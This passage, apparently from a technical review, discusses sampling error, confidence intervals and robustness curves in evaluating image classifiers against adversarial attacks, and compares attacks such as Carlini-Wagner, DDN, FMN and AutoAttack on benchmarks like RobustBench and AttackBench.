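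### First images and random images

All these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the attacked images at random. The first 1,000 images in a file behave like a random sample only if the file's order is unrelated to how hard the images are to attack. If a CIFAR-10 test file were sorted by class, the first 1,000 images would all belong to one class, but the formula would still give a margin of about 3 percentage points.

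Even in a well-shuffled file, everyone who takes the first 1,000 images gets the same sampling error. If ten papers measure the same model on them and agree, their agreement is not evidence about the other 9,000 images. Researchers may also tune a defence on the images they later report results on, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. A fixed set allows paired comparisons between papers, but a published list of randomly drawn images does too, without depending on the order of the file.

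### Different denominators

Many evaluations attack only images that the classifier gets right. Carlini and Wagner did this on ImageNet because a misclassified image needs no change, so including such images would have made the attack's best-case results look artificially good. On CIFAR-10, they took the first 1,000 images, although their network's accuracy was 80%. Their average distances therefore seem to include only correctly classified images for ImageNet, but also misclassified ones for CIFAR-10.

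For robust accuracy, the denominator can reverse a ranking. Take two models tested on the same 1,000 images:

| | Classified correctly before the attack | Attack succeeds on | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 400 | 50% | 40.0% |
| Model B | 700 | 315 | 45% | 38.5% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate but also the lower robust accuracy. Some images that would have counted as successful attacks were left out of its success rate because it misclassified them before the attack. The two models' success rates are also computed on different sets of images, so the paired formula doesn't apply to them directly. Counting every initial mistake as a failure gives both models the same denominator, so the paired formula can be used.

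### Results from different samples in one table

A Carlini-Wagner result on 100 images is less precise than a fixed-step result on 10,000, but a table that lists them side by side doesn't show the difference. In the table from Na and colleagues, the first network with cascade training has a fixed-step result of 69.3%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points if they used the full test set. Its Carlini-Wagner result is 20 survivors out of 100 images, which has a Wilson interval from 13% to 29%.

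Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 69.3% and 20%. At ε = 2/255, iterative gradient sign takes only two or three steps, and it evidently missed most of the errors. Its figure is precise but badly biased, and the other figure is less biased but imprecise, so neither column is good evidence for ranking the networks.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. This also prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against one attack and a second defence is better against another. But it requires running every attack on the same images. If one attack is run on 100 images and another on 10,000, the evaluator can combine the results only on the 100.

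The columns may also use different norms. Evaluators often run Carlini-Wagner in L2 and fixed-step attacks in L∞, so surviving an attack means something different in each column. Testing more images does not make the figures comparable. Carlini and colleagues likewise call it meaningless to compare a defence built for L∞ with one built for L0.

### A documented selection

An October 2026 paper by Shirian and colleagues shows how to document the choice of test images. They study attacks limited in the L1 norm and test the effect of also capping the change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), they ran their main tests of ordinary models on all 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, they used a recorded random seed to draw one validation image from each of the 1,000 classes, and they used the same list of images for every model.

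Testing one image per class keeps the class mix fixed, which should reduce the sampling error. The paper's ordinary 95% Wilson intervals don't account for this, so they are probably somewhat too wide. Correcting them would require an estimate of the variation within each class, which a single image can't provide.

Their success rates cover only the images that each model classified correctly before the attack: 766 for a ResNet-50, 800 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 731 for an adversarially trained model. These counts can be used to convert the success rates to robust accuracy. For example, the attack APGD succeeded on 89.03% of the ResNet-50's 766 images, which leaves 84 that the model still classified correctly, or a robust accuracy of 8.4% over all 1,000 images.

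The vision transformer's results also show an error that the interval does not cover. Without the pixel cap, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the 800 images, which gives a Wilson interval from 60.1% to 66.8%. With a cap of 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75% of the same images. Every change that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the true uncapped success rate on these images is at least 78.75%, about 12 points above the top of the interval. The uncapped attack missed many images that it could have changed successfully. Shirian and colleagues attribute cases where the capped attack does better to limited computation. When they ran APGD five times instead of once in a separate test on 700 images with the ResNet-50, the capped attack's lead shrank from 4 points to 2.

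## What small samples do to average, median and extreme distances

If each image scores 1 or 0, the standard error of the share scoring 1 can't exceed 0.5/√n, but that limit doesn't apply to distances. A single image that is very hard to attack can affect the average distance more than dozens of ordinary ones, so the sampling error depends heavily on whether the evaluator reports the average, the median or an extreme. The distances in the worked examples below are invented.

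### A few very robust images

The standard error of an average distance is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the distances and n is the number of images. Because s is calculated from squared deviations from the average, a few images with extreme distances can account for most of it.

Suppose 99% of images have distances that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the other 1% have a distance of 10. The true average is 1.09. The average of 100 random images has a standard error of 0.098, but without the very robust 1% it would be 0.04. The sample average depends mainly on how many of the very robust images the sample includes.

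| Very robust images among 100 | Share of samples | Typical average | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.09 | 0.90 to 1.28 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.18 | 0.92 to 1.44 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.27 or higher | 0.96 to 1.58 (for three) |

The first row follows from 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, the chance that a sample of 100 images includes none from a group that makes up 1% of the population. In those samples, the evaluator cannot tell from the data that a group is missing, and the interval is narrowest when the average is too low. The nominal 95% interval misses the true average in more than a fifth of all samples. With 1,000 images, the chance of missing the group entirely falls to about 0.004%.

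Real distances can also have a long upper tail, though a milder one. In Rony and colleagues' ImageNet test, the full Carlini-Wagner search gave an average distance of 0.469 and a median of 0.398. Searches that get stuck far from the nearest error lengthen the tail further and raise the average more than the median, as DeepFool's did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. The closest results from three attacks had an average of 0.66 and a median of 0.58, while DeepFool's average was 1.49, more than twice as high, and its median was 0.96, 65% higher.

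### Averages over successful attacks

An average over successes can fall when the attack gets worse. Suppose two attacks run on the same five images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average over successes | Median, failures counted as largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough attack | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Shortened attack | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | failed | failed | 0.9 | 1.2 |

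The shortened attack did worse on every image, but its average distance is 40% lower because that average excludes the two most robust images. The median rises from 1.0 to 1.2, as it should for a weaker attack.

The same thing happened in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions. With the loss based on the gap between probabilities, the average distance fell from 4.55 for the easiest wrong class to 2.93 for the hardest, although the hardest class can't be closer than the easiest for any image. The average fell because the success rate dropped from 80% to 18%.

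Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. An evaluator can treat a failed attack as a censored distance, larger than the search limit, and rank it above every measured distance. The median is then usable as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail. If more than half fail, the evaluator can report only that the median exceeds the limit.

Failed attacks are only partly like censored observations. A patient who is alive five years into a medical study has survived at least that long, but a failed attack gives no lower bound on the true minimal distance, which may be tiny. Counting the failure as a large distance therefore adds attack bias.

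Rony and colleagues report averages over successes but count failures in their medians, giving each failed image its distance to a uniform grey image. For a digit in pure black and white, that distance is 0.5 × √784 = 14, far above any median they report on MNIST. DeepFool failed on 24.6% of the MNIST images and had an average of 1.97 and a median of 2.29. Their tables of targeted attacks give only averages over successes. The search with a fixed c reached the hardest class for 31.7% of MNIST images, so a median that counted failures would have been the distance given to a failed image, which would have exposed the problem.

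Assigning a large distance to each failed attack makes the average depend on the distance chosen. In the five-image example, the average is 2.54 if each failure counts as 5 and 4.54 if it counts as 10. The median is 1.2 in both cases.

An average can still work if the evaluator fixes a limit in advance and counts every larger distance and every failed attack as the limit. With a limit of 2, the thorough attack averages 1.26 and the shortened one 1.34, so the thorough attack correctly gets the smaller average. This capped average equals the area under the robustness curve from 0 to the limit, and one very robust image can't dominate it.

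### A confidence interval for the median

If no two distances are equal, half of all images have distances below the true median. The number of images below it in a random sample of 100 therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, however the distances are distributed. That number is between 40 and 60 in 96.5% of samples. In those samples, the 40th-smallest distance is below the true median and the 61st-smallest is above it, so the two values form a 96.5% confidence interval for the median. The next narrower interval, from the 41st to the 60th, has a confidence level of only 94.3%.

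Penn State's *For A Median* gives the corresponding interval for a sample of 18, which runs from the fifth value to the fourteenth with 96.92% confidence. For samples larger than about 20, it replaces the binomial count with a normal distribution that has mean 0.5n and variance 0.25n. For 1,000 images, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 15.8, so the interval runs from the 469th distance to the 532nd.

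The method also works for other points on the robustness curve. The University of York's *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* explains that the number of observations below the q quantile follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and q. The 0.1 quantile is the limit ε at which robust accuracy has fallen to 90%. With 1,000 images, its 95% interval runs from about the 81st smallest distance to the 120th.

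These intervals depend only on the order of the distances, so the same two images mark the ends whether the evaluator records the distance, its logarithm, or its square (which the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises). The intervals can still be computed when some attacks fail, provided that the upper end falls on a successful attack. With 100 images, this allows up to 39 failures.

The median can be less precise than the average. Real Statistics' *Sample Median Theorem* puts the median's standard error at about 1.25 times the average's in large samples, so the median needs 57% more images to match the average's precision. The page applies this factor to symmetric distributions in general, but 1.25 is the factor for the normal distribution, and with heavier tails the median can be more precise. In the example with the very robust 1%, if the other distances are normally distributed, the median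 has a standard error of about 0.05 and the average 0.098. Without that 1%, the average would be slightly more precise than the median, with a standard error of 0.04.

A median also leaves out most of the curve. If a defence doubled the distances of the most robust 40% of images, the median would not change. Cinà and colleagues object that the median doesn't show whether an attack succeeds at larger limits, which evaluators need to know if they suspect a faulty implementation.

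### A band for the whole robustness curve

A confidence interval for robust accuracy at one perturbation limit ε applies only to that ε. If an evaluator draws the whole curve with a 95% interval at every ε, the chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy is greater than 5%. The problem is worse if the evaluator chooses ε after looking at the curve.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers every limit at once. The three mathematicians proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the best possible one. For n independent random images, the probability that the measured curve is anywhere more than λ/√n from the curve for all images is at most

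*2·exp(−2λ²).*

Setting this to 5% gives λ = √(ln(40)/2) = 1.358, and dividing by √n gives the half-width of a 95% band.

| Images | Band for the whole curve | Margin at a single ε, if robust accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±6.1 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |

At 50% robust accuracy, the band is about 1.4 times as wide as the single interval. The ratio is much larger near the ends of the curve, because the band has the same width everywhere, while the single interval shrinks as robust accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart inequality* (2024) improves on the band with a bound that adapts to the local variance of the curve.

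Massart's bound holds for any distribution, continuous or not, according to MIT course notes. This matters for robustness curves because every image that the classifier misclassifies without an attack has a distance of exactly 0, so the curve jumps at the start.

Rony and colleagues say that their DDN-trained models outperform Mądry and colleagues' models at every ε. To compare two curves, an evaluator can give each a 97.5% band, so that both bands are correct at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 images, each band is ±4.7 points, so the curves must be more than 9.4 points apart for the bands not to overlap. On CIFAR-10, the DDN-trained model led by 11.5 points at ε = 0.5 and by 15.5 points at ε = 1 (39.9% against 24.4%). On MNIST, it led by 36 points at ε = 2. If the first 1,000 images behave like a random sample, these leads are too large to be sampling error. But near ε = 0 on CIFAR-10,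 the lead must shrink to roughly the 1.7-point difference in ordinary accuracy. These bands can't confirm a lead that small, though a paired comparison at a single ε would have a better chance.

The upper edge of the band is valid even when the attack misses errors, because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy. Massart's one-sided bound, exp(−2λ²), gives λ = 1.224 at 5%. With 1,000 random images, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that true robust accuracy is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured curve at every distance. The lower edge has no such guarantee, because attack bias may have raised the whole curve.

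### The smallest and largest distances

The average or median distance in a random sample can be higher or lower than in the full set. The smallest distance in a sample can't be below the full set's smallest, and the largest can't be above the full set's largest, so sampling tends to overestimate the minimum and underestimate the maximum. Averaging results over many samples would not remove this bias.

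If an evaluator draws 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sample includes the least robust image only one time in ten. On average, the smallest distance in the sample is the tenth-smallest in the set, since (10,000 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 10. With 100 images, it is the 99th-smallest. (Images that the classifier already gets wrong have to be left out first, or the smallest distance is simply 0.)

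Attack bias also lengthens measured distances, so it adds to the small-sample overestimate of the smallest distance. Small samples underestimate the largest distance, so there the two errors can offset each other, and an estimate that looks right may be so only by chance.

A larger sample helps only if it is large enough to include the rare cases. A random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and a sample of 1,000 has about the same chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1%. An evaluator needs 299 images for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the 1% group. If the group is known in advance, sampling from it directly takes far fewer.

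An attack score based on areas can still depend heavily on the largest distance in the sample. Cinà and colleagues compare the area under an attack's robustness curve with the area under a combined curve, which uses the closest result from any attack for each image. They subtract each area from the area of a rectangle, then divide the attack's difference by the combined one. The rectangle's height is the model's ordinary accuracy, and its width is ε₀, the largest distance in the combined results, at which no image remains robust. Suppose the accuracy is 90%, the attack's area is 0.7 and the combined area is 0.6. With ε₀ = 2, the score is (1.8 − 0.7)/(1.8 − 0.6) = 92%. Adding one image with a combined distance of 4 to a large sample barely changes the areas, but raises the score to (3.6 − 0.7)/(3.6 − 0.6) = 97%.

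Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. Repeating their tests on fewer images would tend to give a smaller ε₀ and lower scores for the same attacks. This would not by itself change the ranking of attacks on one model, because they all share the same rectangle.

### Sampled target classes on ImageNet

For each image, Carlini and Wagner also needed two extremes, the distances to the easiest and hardest wrong classes. On ImageNet, they searched for both among only 100 randomly chosen target classes, about a tenth of the total.

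Testing only a random 100 of the 999 wrong classes overstates the distance to the easiest class and understates the distance to the hardest. The sample includes the easiest class only 10% of the time. On average, the easiest class in the sample is about the tenth-easiest of all 999, and the hardest is about the tenth-hardest. For the L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner report average distances of 0.32 for the easiest class and 2.22 for the hardest, so the true gap is probably wider. Their average for a random target, 0.96, does not have this bias. Attacking more images would not correct the other two averages, because the bias is the same for every image.

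The size of the bias depends on how the distances are spread over the classes. If they rise evenly from 0.3 to 2.3, the distance to the easiest of 100 random classes averages 0.32, close to the true minimum of 0.3. Suppose instead that the image shows a dog, five similar breeds are 0.3 away and every other class is at least 0.9 away. A random draw of 100 classes misses all five breeds 59% of the time, so the average reported distance to the easiest class is at least 0.65, more than double the true 0.3.

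Results from other papers can't easily show which case is closer to the truth, because differences in set-up could be larger than the bias. For example, DeepFool's average distance for Inception v3 was 0.91 in Carlini and Wagner's test and 0.38 in Rony and colleagues'. An evaluator could reduce the bias by targeting the incorrect classes with the highest logits on the original image, which are more likely to include the nearest class, but this would not help to find the hardest one.

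### Many attacks on the same image

Rony and colleagues ran 9,000 targeted attacks per experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, nine for each of 1,000 images, and 100,000 on ImageNet. Attacks on the same image tend to give similar results, so there are fewer independent observations than attacks. If one image lies far from every boundary, all nine of its distances are long.

Let r be the correlation between two results for the same image, and m the number of attacks per image. The variance of the overall average is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent attacks, and the equivalent number of independent attacks is

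*n·m / (1 + (m − 1)r).*

With n = 1,000, m = 9 and r = 0.5, the divisor is 5, so the 9,000 attacks carry as much information about the average as 1,800 independent attacks. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption for illustration.

| Correlation within an image | 9 targets on 1,000 images | 100 targets on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 9,174 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 1,980 |
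| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 9 targets to 100 takes eleven times as much computation and adds the equivalent of 180 independent attacks. Adding targets cannot raise the total above n/r, which is 2,000 here, so exceeding that limit requires more images.

Rony and colleagues' success rates give some idea of how real results cluster. In their ImageNet test with one fixed c, 96.74% of the 100,000 attacks succeeded, with 100 target classes for each of 1,000 images. If the failures had been spread at random, only 0.9674¹⁰⁰ = 3.6% of the images would have had no failures. In fact, the attack reached all 100 classes for 66.2% of the images, so the other 338 images accounted for all of the about 3,260 failures.

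On MNIST, by contrast, the search with four values of c succeeded in 96.11% of cases. If the failures had been random, 70.0% of the images would have had none, and 69.9% actually had none. Either the failures hardly clustered by image, or some target classes were harder than others for most images, which would hide the clustering. Distances may be correlated to a different degree than failures, so evaluators have to estimate that correlation from their own results.

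A simpler solution is to average the nine distances for each image and then compute the standard error from the 1,000 image averages. This needs no estimate of r. For a median or a success rate, the evaluator can bootstrap by resampling images, keeping each image's nine results together.

Clustering matters most when there are very few images. Carlini, Katz and colleagues' comparison with exact minima used 90 cases per network and norm, from only ten images. If cases from the same image had a correlation of 0.5, the 90 cases would give only as much information as 18 independent ones, even if the verifier had finished them all.

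## 2018–2026: cheaper searches and full test sets

The default Carlini-Wagner schedule allows about 180,000 forward and backward passes per image, largely because the attack has to find c by trial and error. Several attacks published since 2018 avoid this search and can work with about 2,000 passes. The L2 distances they find are usually within a few percent of the full schedule's and often shorter, so it is no longer clear what benefit the remaining passes provide.

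### DDN

DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", is the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed in 2018. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and adjusts the sphere's radius r as it goes. It starts with no perturbation and r = 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and rescale it to a set length α.
2. Add the rescaled gradient to the perturbation.
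3. Shrink r by 5% if the network misclassified the image before this step, and enlarge it by 5% if not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length r, which puts it on the new sphere.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an image file.

The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. At the end, DDN returns the closest misclassified image it has found.

In the linear example with the boundary at 0.5, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so only the radius r matters. It rises to 1.05, then falls by 5% at a time to 0.486 at the 16th iteration, just short of the boundary. It then alternates between the two sides. One increase and one decrease multiply r by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each misclassified image is 0.25% closer to the original than the last. After 33 iterations, the closest one is 0.5007 from the original.

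In a deep network, the gradient usually points partly sideways, along the sphere. The rescaling in step 4 cancels the outward part of the step, and the sideways part turns the perturbation towards a direction in which a smaller sphere may be enough. This is why DDN doesn't need c. Because step 1 gives every gradient the same length, DDN can also use cross-entropy, even though its gradient is tiny near the original image.

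The 5% comes from the image format. The smallest possible change to an image file is one brightness step in one value, or 1/255, and any perturbation smaller than 1.5/255 (about 0.006) can round to it. Shrinking r by 5% a hundred times takes it from 1 to about 0.006, so DDN can reach even the smallest change in 100 iterations.

The table gives average L2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset.

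| | Carlini-Wagner, full schedule | DDN, 100 gradients | DDN, 1,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On MNIST, DDN with 100 gradients found distances 4% longer than the full search did, and DDN with 1,000 gradients found distances 2% longer. The 100-gradient run took 1.5 seconds for all 1,000 images, while the full search took 14 minutes. On ImageNet, DDN found shorter distances in under 10 minutes than Carlini-Wagner did in 35.5 hours.

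The full search also found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Its average distance was 0.280 over all target classes and 0.391 for the hardest, compared with 0.287 and 0.405 for DDN with 1,000 gradients. On ImageNet, DDN averaged 1.22 for the hardest class and Carlini-Wagner averaged 2.22, but these averages probably cover different photographs and target classes, because Rony and colleagues took the 2.22 from Carlini and Wagner's paper.

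### FAB and FMN

DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues explain that always stretching the perturbation to full length keeps the attack from exploring nearby images, which is a problem in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, an attack for L1, L2 and L∞ distances. FAB treats the boundary near the current image as flat and finds the points on it, with valid pixel values, that are nearest to the current image and to the original. It then moves to a point between the two, which pulls the search towards the original. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back. The paper reports shorter distances on average than the best earlier attacks, even with limited computing. Pintor and colleagues agree that FAB needs relatively few steps, but point out that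 each step requires solving an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation.

Their own attack, FMN (2021), extends DDN's idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It also shrinks the radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure, with four main changes:

- It treats the radius as a limit. A perturbation that is too long is cut back, but a shorter one stays as it is. For L∞ this means clipping each change, and for L0 it means keeping only the largest changes.
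- It lowers the gap between logits, as Carlini and Wagner do, because a saturated softmax affects this loss less than cross-entropy.
- It calculates the radius from the gradient until it finds its first error.
- The percentage by which the radius changes gets smaller during the run, so the attack settles closer to the boundary.

FMN calculates the radius by dividing the gap by the size of the gradient and adding the size of the current perturbation. The gradient's size is its L2 norm for an L2 attack, the sum of its absolute entries for L∞, and its largest absolute entry for L1. In the first section's example, the gap was 1 and the gradient (3, 4), which gives radii of 1/5, 1/7 and 1/4. These are the exact minimal distances for a linear classifier, but only a starting point for a deep network.

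Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and allowed every attack at least 1,000 forward passes. They report that FMN converged faster and found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks for L0, L1 and L∞, and roughly matched the best of them for L2. They also say that FMN reaches a good local minimum only if the steps become small enough and the run is long enough.

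### AutoAttack and the shared leaderboard

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence at one ε instead of measuring distances. Each later attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

The first two attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between logits by the highest logit minus the third-highest. For logits of 2, 1 and −1, this gives (2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)) = 1/3. Multiplying all three logits by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, still gives 1/3, so the scaling that stopped earlier attacks has no effect on this loss. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth is Square, which changes random square patches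 and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein combine four different attacks because some of them fail badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well in their tests. Combining attacks can also find more errors than using one alone, because two attacks that leave a model with the same robust accuracy may succeed on different images. All settings are fixed across datasets, models and norms, so an evaluator cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

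The number of passes per image rises almost linearly with a model's robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues measured about 190 passes on models with almost no robust accuracy and 7,566 on one with 77%. This trend implies that an image that survives all four attacks takes about 9,700 passes.

RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, made AutoAttack a shared standard. The leaderboard uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on 5,000 images is 1.4 percentage points, less than half the margin on 1,000. By 2022, RobustBench listed more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. RobustBench also gives the best known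 robust accuracy for each model, which is lower than the AutoAttack result if another attack has found more errors.

AutoAttack needs 7,000 passes per image, or 70 million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. In Rony and colleagues' test, the Carlini-Wagner search took about 72 million passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though it often stopped early. An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at only one ε can therefore use AutoAttack to test ten times as many images with about the same computation.

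### Carlini-Wagner in AttackBench

The broadest comparison for minimal distances is AttackBench (2024), in which Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 or so attacks. They used five models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and four models on 5,000 random ImageNet images. Each attack could use 2,000 passes per image. At that limit, the software returned the correct class and a gradient of zero to stop further progress, then kept the misclassified image closest to the original that the attack had found.

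The default Carlini-Wagner schedule can't finish within the limit of 1,000 gradients, which covers only a tenth of a single search step. Cinà and colleagues therefore shortened the attack so that its whole search over c would fit. If the limit were split evenly over nine values of c, each would get about 111 iterations.

The table shows the area-based scores, described in the previous section, of five libraries' L2 versions on the CIFAR-10 models, in percent. An attack scores 100 if no other attack found a closer error on any image. "Hidden gradients" refers to a defence that makes gradients unhelpful to an attacker.

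| Implementation | No defence | Certified training | Confidence-calibrated training | Hidden gradients | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
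| DDN (Foolbox), for comparison | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

DDN had the highest average for L2 on both datasets. The best Carlini-Wagner version ranked between 9th and 22nd of 42, depending on the model. It came within three points of the top score on the undefended model and the one with extra training data, so a shortened search can still do well, but it was 28 points behind on the certified model. No Carlini-Wagner version reached the top five in any norm, and the L∞ versions were among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10.

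The pass limit explains only part of this. The torchattacks runs ended after 163 to 553 gradients on average, well before the limit. ART's version computes the gradients of two logits separately, so it used about three backward passes for every forward pass and completed fewer iterations than the others.

Newer attacks can also fail badly, as the original FAB code did on the model with hidden gradients, where it scored 1.4, far below every Carlini-Wagner version. For L∞, two versions of APGD scored highest on CIFAR-10. APGD works at only one ε at a time, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per image, doubling or halving ε until they had both a success and a failure and then narrowing the interval.

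These scores don't show whether the full schedule is still worth running. They compare each attack with the closest errors that any attack found within 2,000 passes, so an attack can score close to 100 and still miss closer errors that a search of 180,000 passes would find. Rony and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that such errors exist, though the distances differed by only 2%.

### The same attack in different libraries

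In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn, based on AttackBench, that two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. The L1 version of APGD scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 in one implementation and 26 in ART. ART runs five random starts by default, while the original code runs one. The extra starts used up the passes at large values of ε, so the attack never reached the smaller ones.

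On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9 for L2 and 97.0 for L∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. By default, AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio loss and the original uses cross-entropy. An evaluator who names only the attack leaves out the implementation, which changed the score here by more than 57 points.

Rounding also affects an attack's score. AdvLib includes two versions of DDN, one of which apparently skips the rounding to 256 levels. On the model with confidence-calibrated training, that version scored 98.0 and the other 82.4. The unrounded distances are shorter, but an image file may not be able to store those images.

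### Ensembles of minimum-perturbation attacks

No attack in AttackBench found the closest error on every image, so Scionis and colleagues (2026) combined several attacks and kept the closest result for each image. They built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Each attack run could use up to 1,000 passes, and an attack could have extra runs from random starting points or towards particular wrong classes.

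They started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever run improved the average score most per pass. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The largest ensemble used a fifteenth of the passes allowed for the full Carlini-Wagner attack.

The candidates included DDN but not Carlini-Wagner. For L2, the procedure didn't select DDN at any size. Instead, it chose a version of APGD that adjusts its own radius, along with two other attacks, ALMA and PDGD. ALMA and PDGD return to using a weighted penalty, but they adjust the weight during a single descent, whereas Carlini-Wagner restarts the descent for each value of c.

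The next table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-pass ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the average difference in measured robust accuracy at the usual ε. A lower value means the ensemble found more errors.

| Norm | Whole curve | Customary ε only | Ensemble's robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
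| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

In one of the L2 gains, an ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. The ensembles did worst under L∞ at the usual ε, the test most defences are built for. Their average loss there was only two images in 1,000, and the largest was nine.

The whole-curve comparison slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it was. If robust accuracy fell evenly from 90% to 0% over the ten values, the ten runs would also take about 45,000 passes per image, nearly four times as many as the largest ensemble.

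Increasing the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score on the held-out models only slightly, from 97.8 to 98.9 for L1 and from 99.3 to 99.6 for L∞. Scionis and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest ensemble when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve is already below the old model's 12,000-pass curve, the evaluator can stop, because more passes can only lower it further. That saves two thirds of the computing, but it assumes that the old model's curve is close to its true robustness, and a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

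Every attack in the ensembles follows gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't properly test a defence that hides its gradients. AutoAttack partly avoids this weakness because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients.

### One ε or the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues want robustness curves to replace leaderboards that use a single ε, mainly because rankings depend on ε. 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved five places or more under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under L∞. On CIFAR-10, two models swap places under L2 when ε is larger than the usual value.

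Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. At the customary L2 limit, five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack. With 1,000 test images, a difference of 16 images can therefore move a model four places. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped places beyond the customary limit.

One argument for using a single ε is that evaluators choose it so that the change preserves the image's true class. Far beyond that limit, a "misclassification" may be correct. Rony and colleagues found an example with their robust MNIST model, where the attack had turned a 0 into a 6. A curve that extends to such distances counts the model's correct answer as an error. A single ε is also easier to test thoroughly, since every pass goes towards one yes-or-no question per image, and the L∞ results suggest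 that this helps.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real model on each image. This avoids choosing ε, but it gives a gain at a very large ε the same weight as an equal gain at a small one. They acknowledge that the area doesn't show where on the curve a model is robust, and advise evaluators to consider which distances matter for their purpose.

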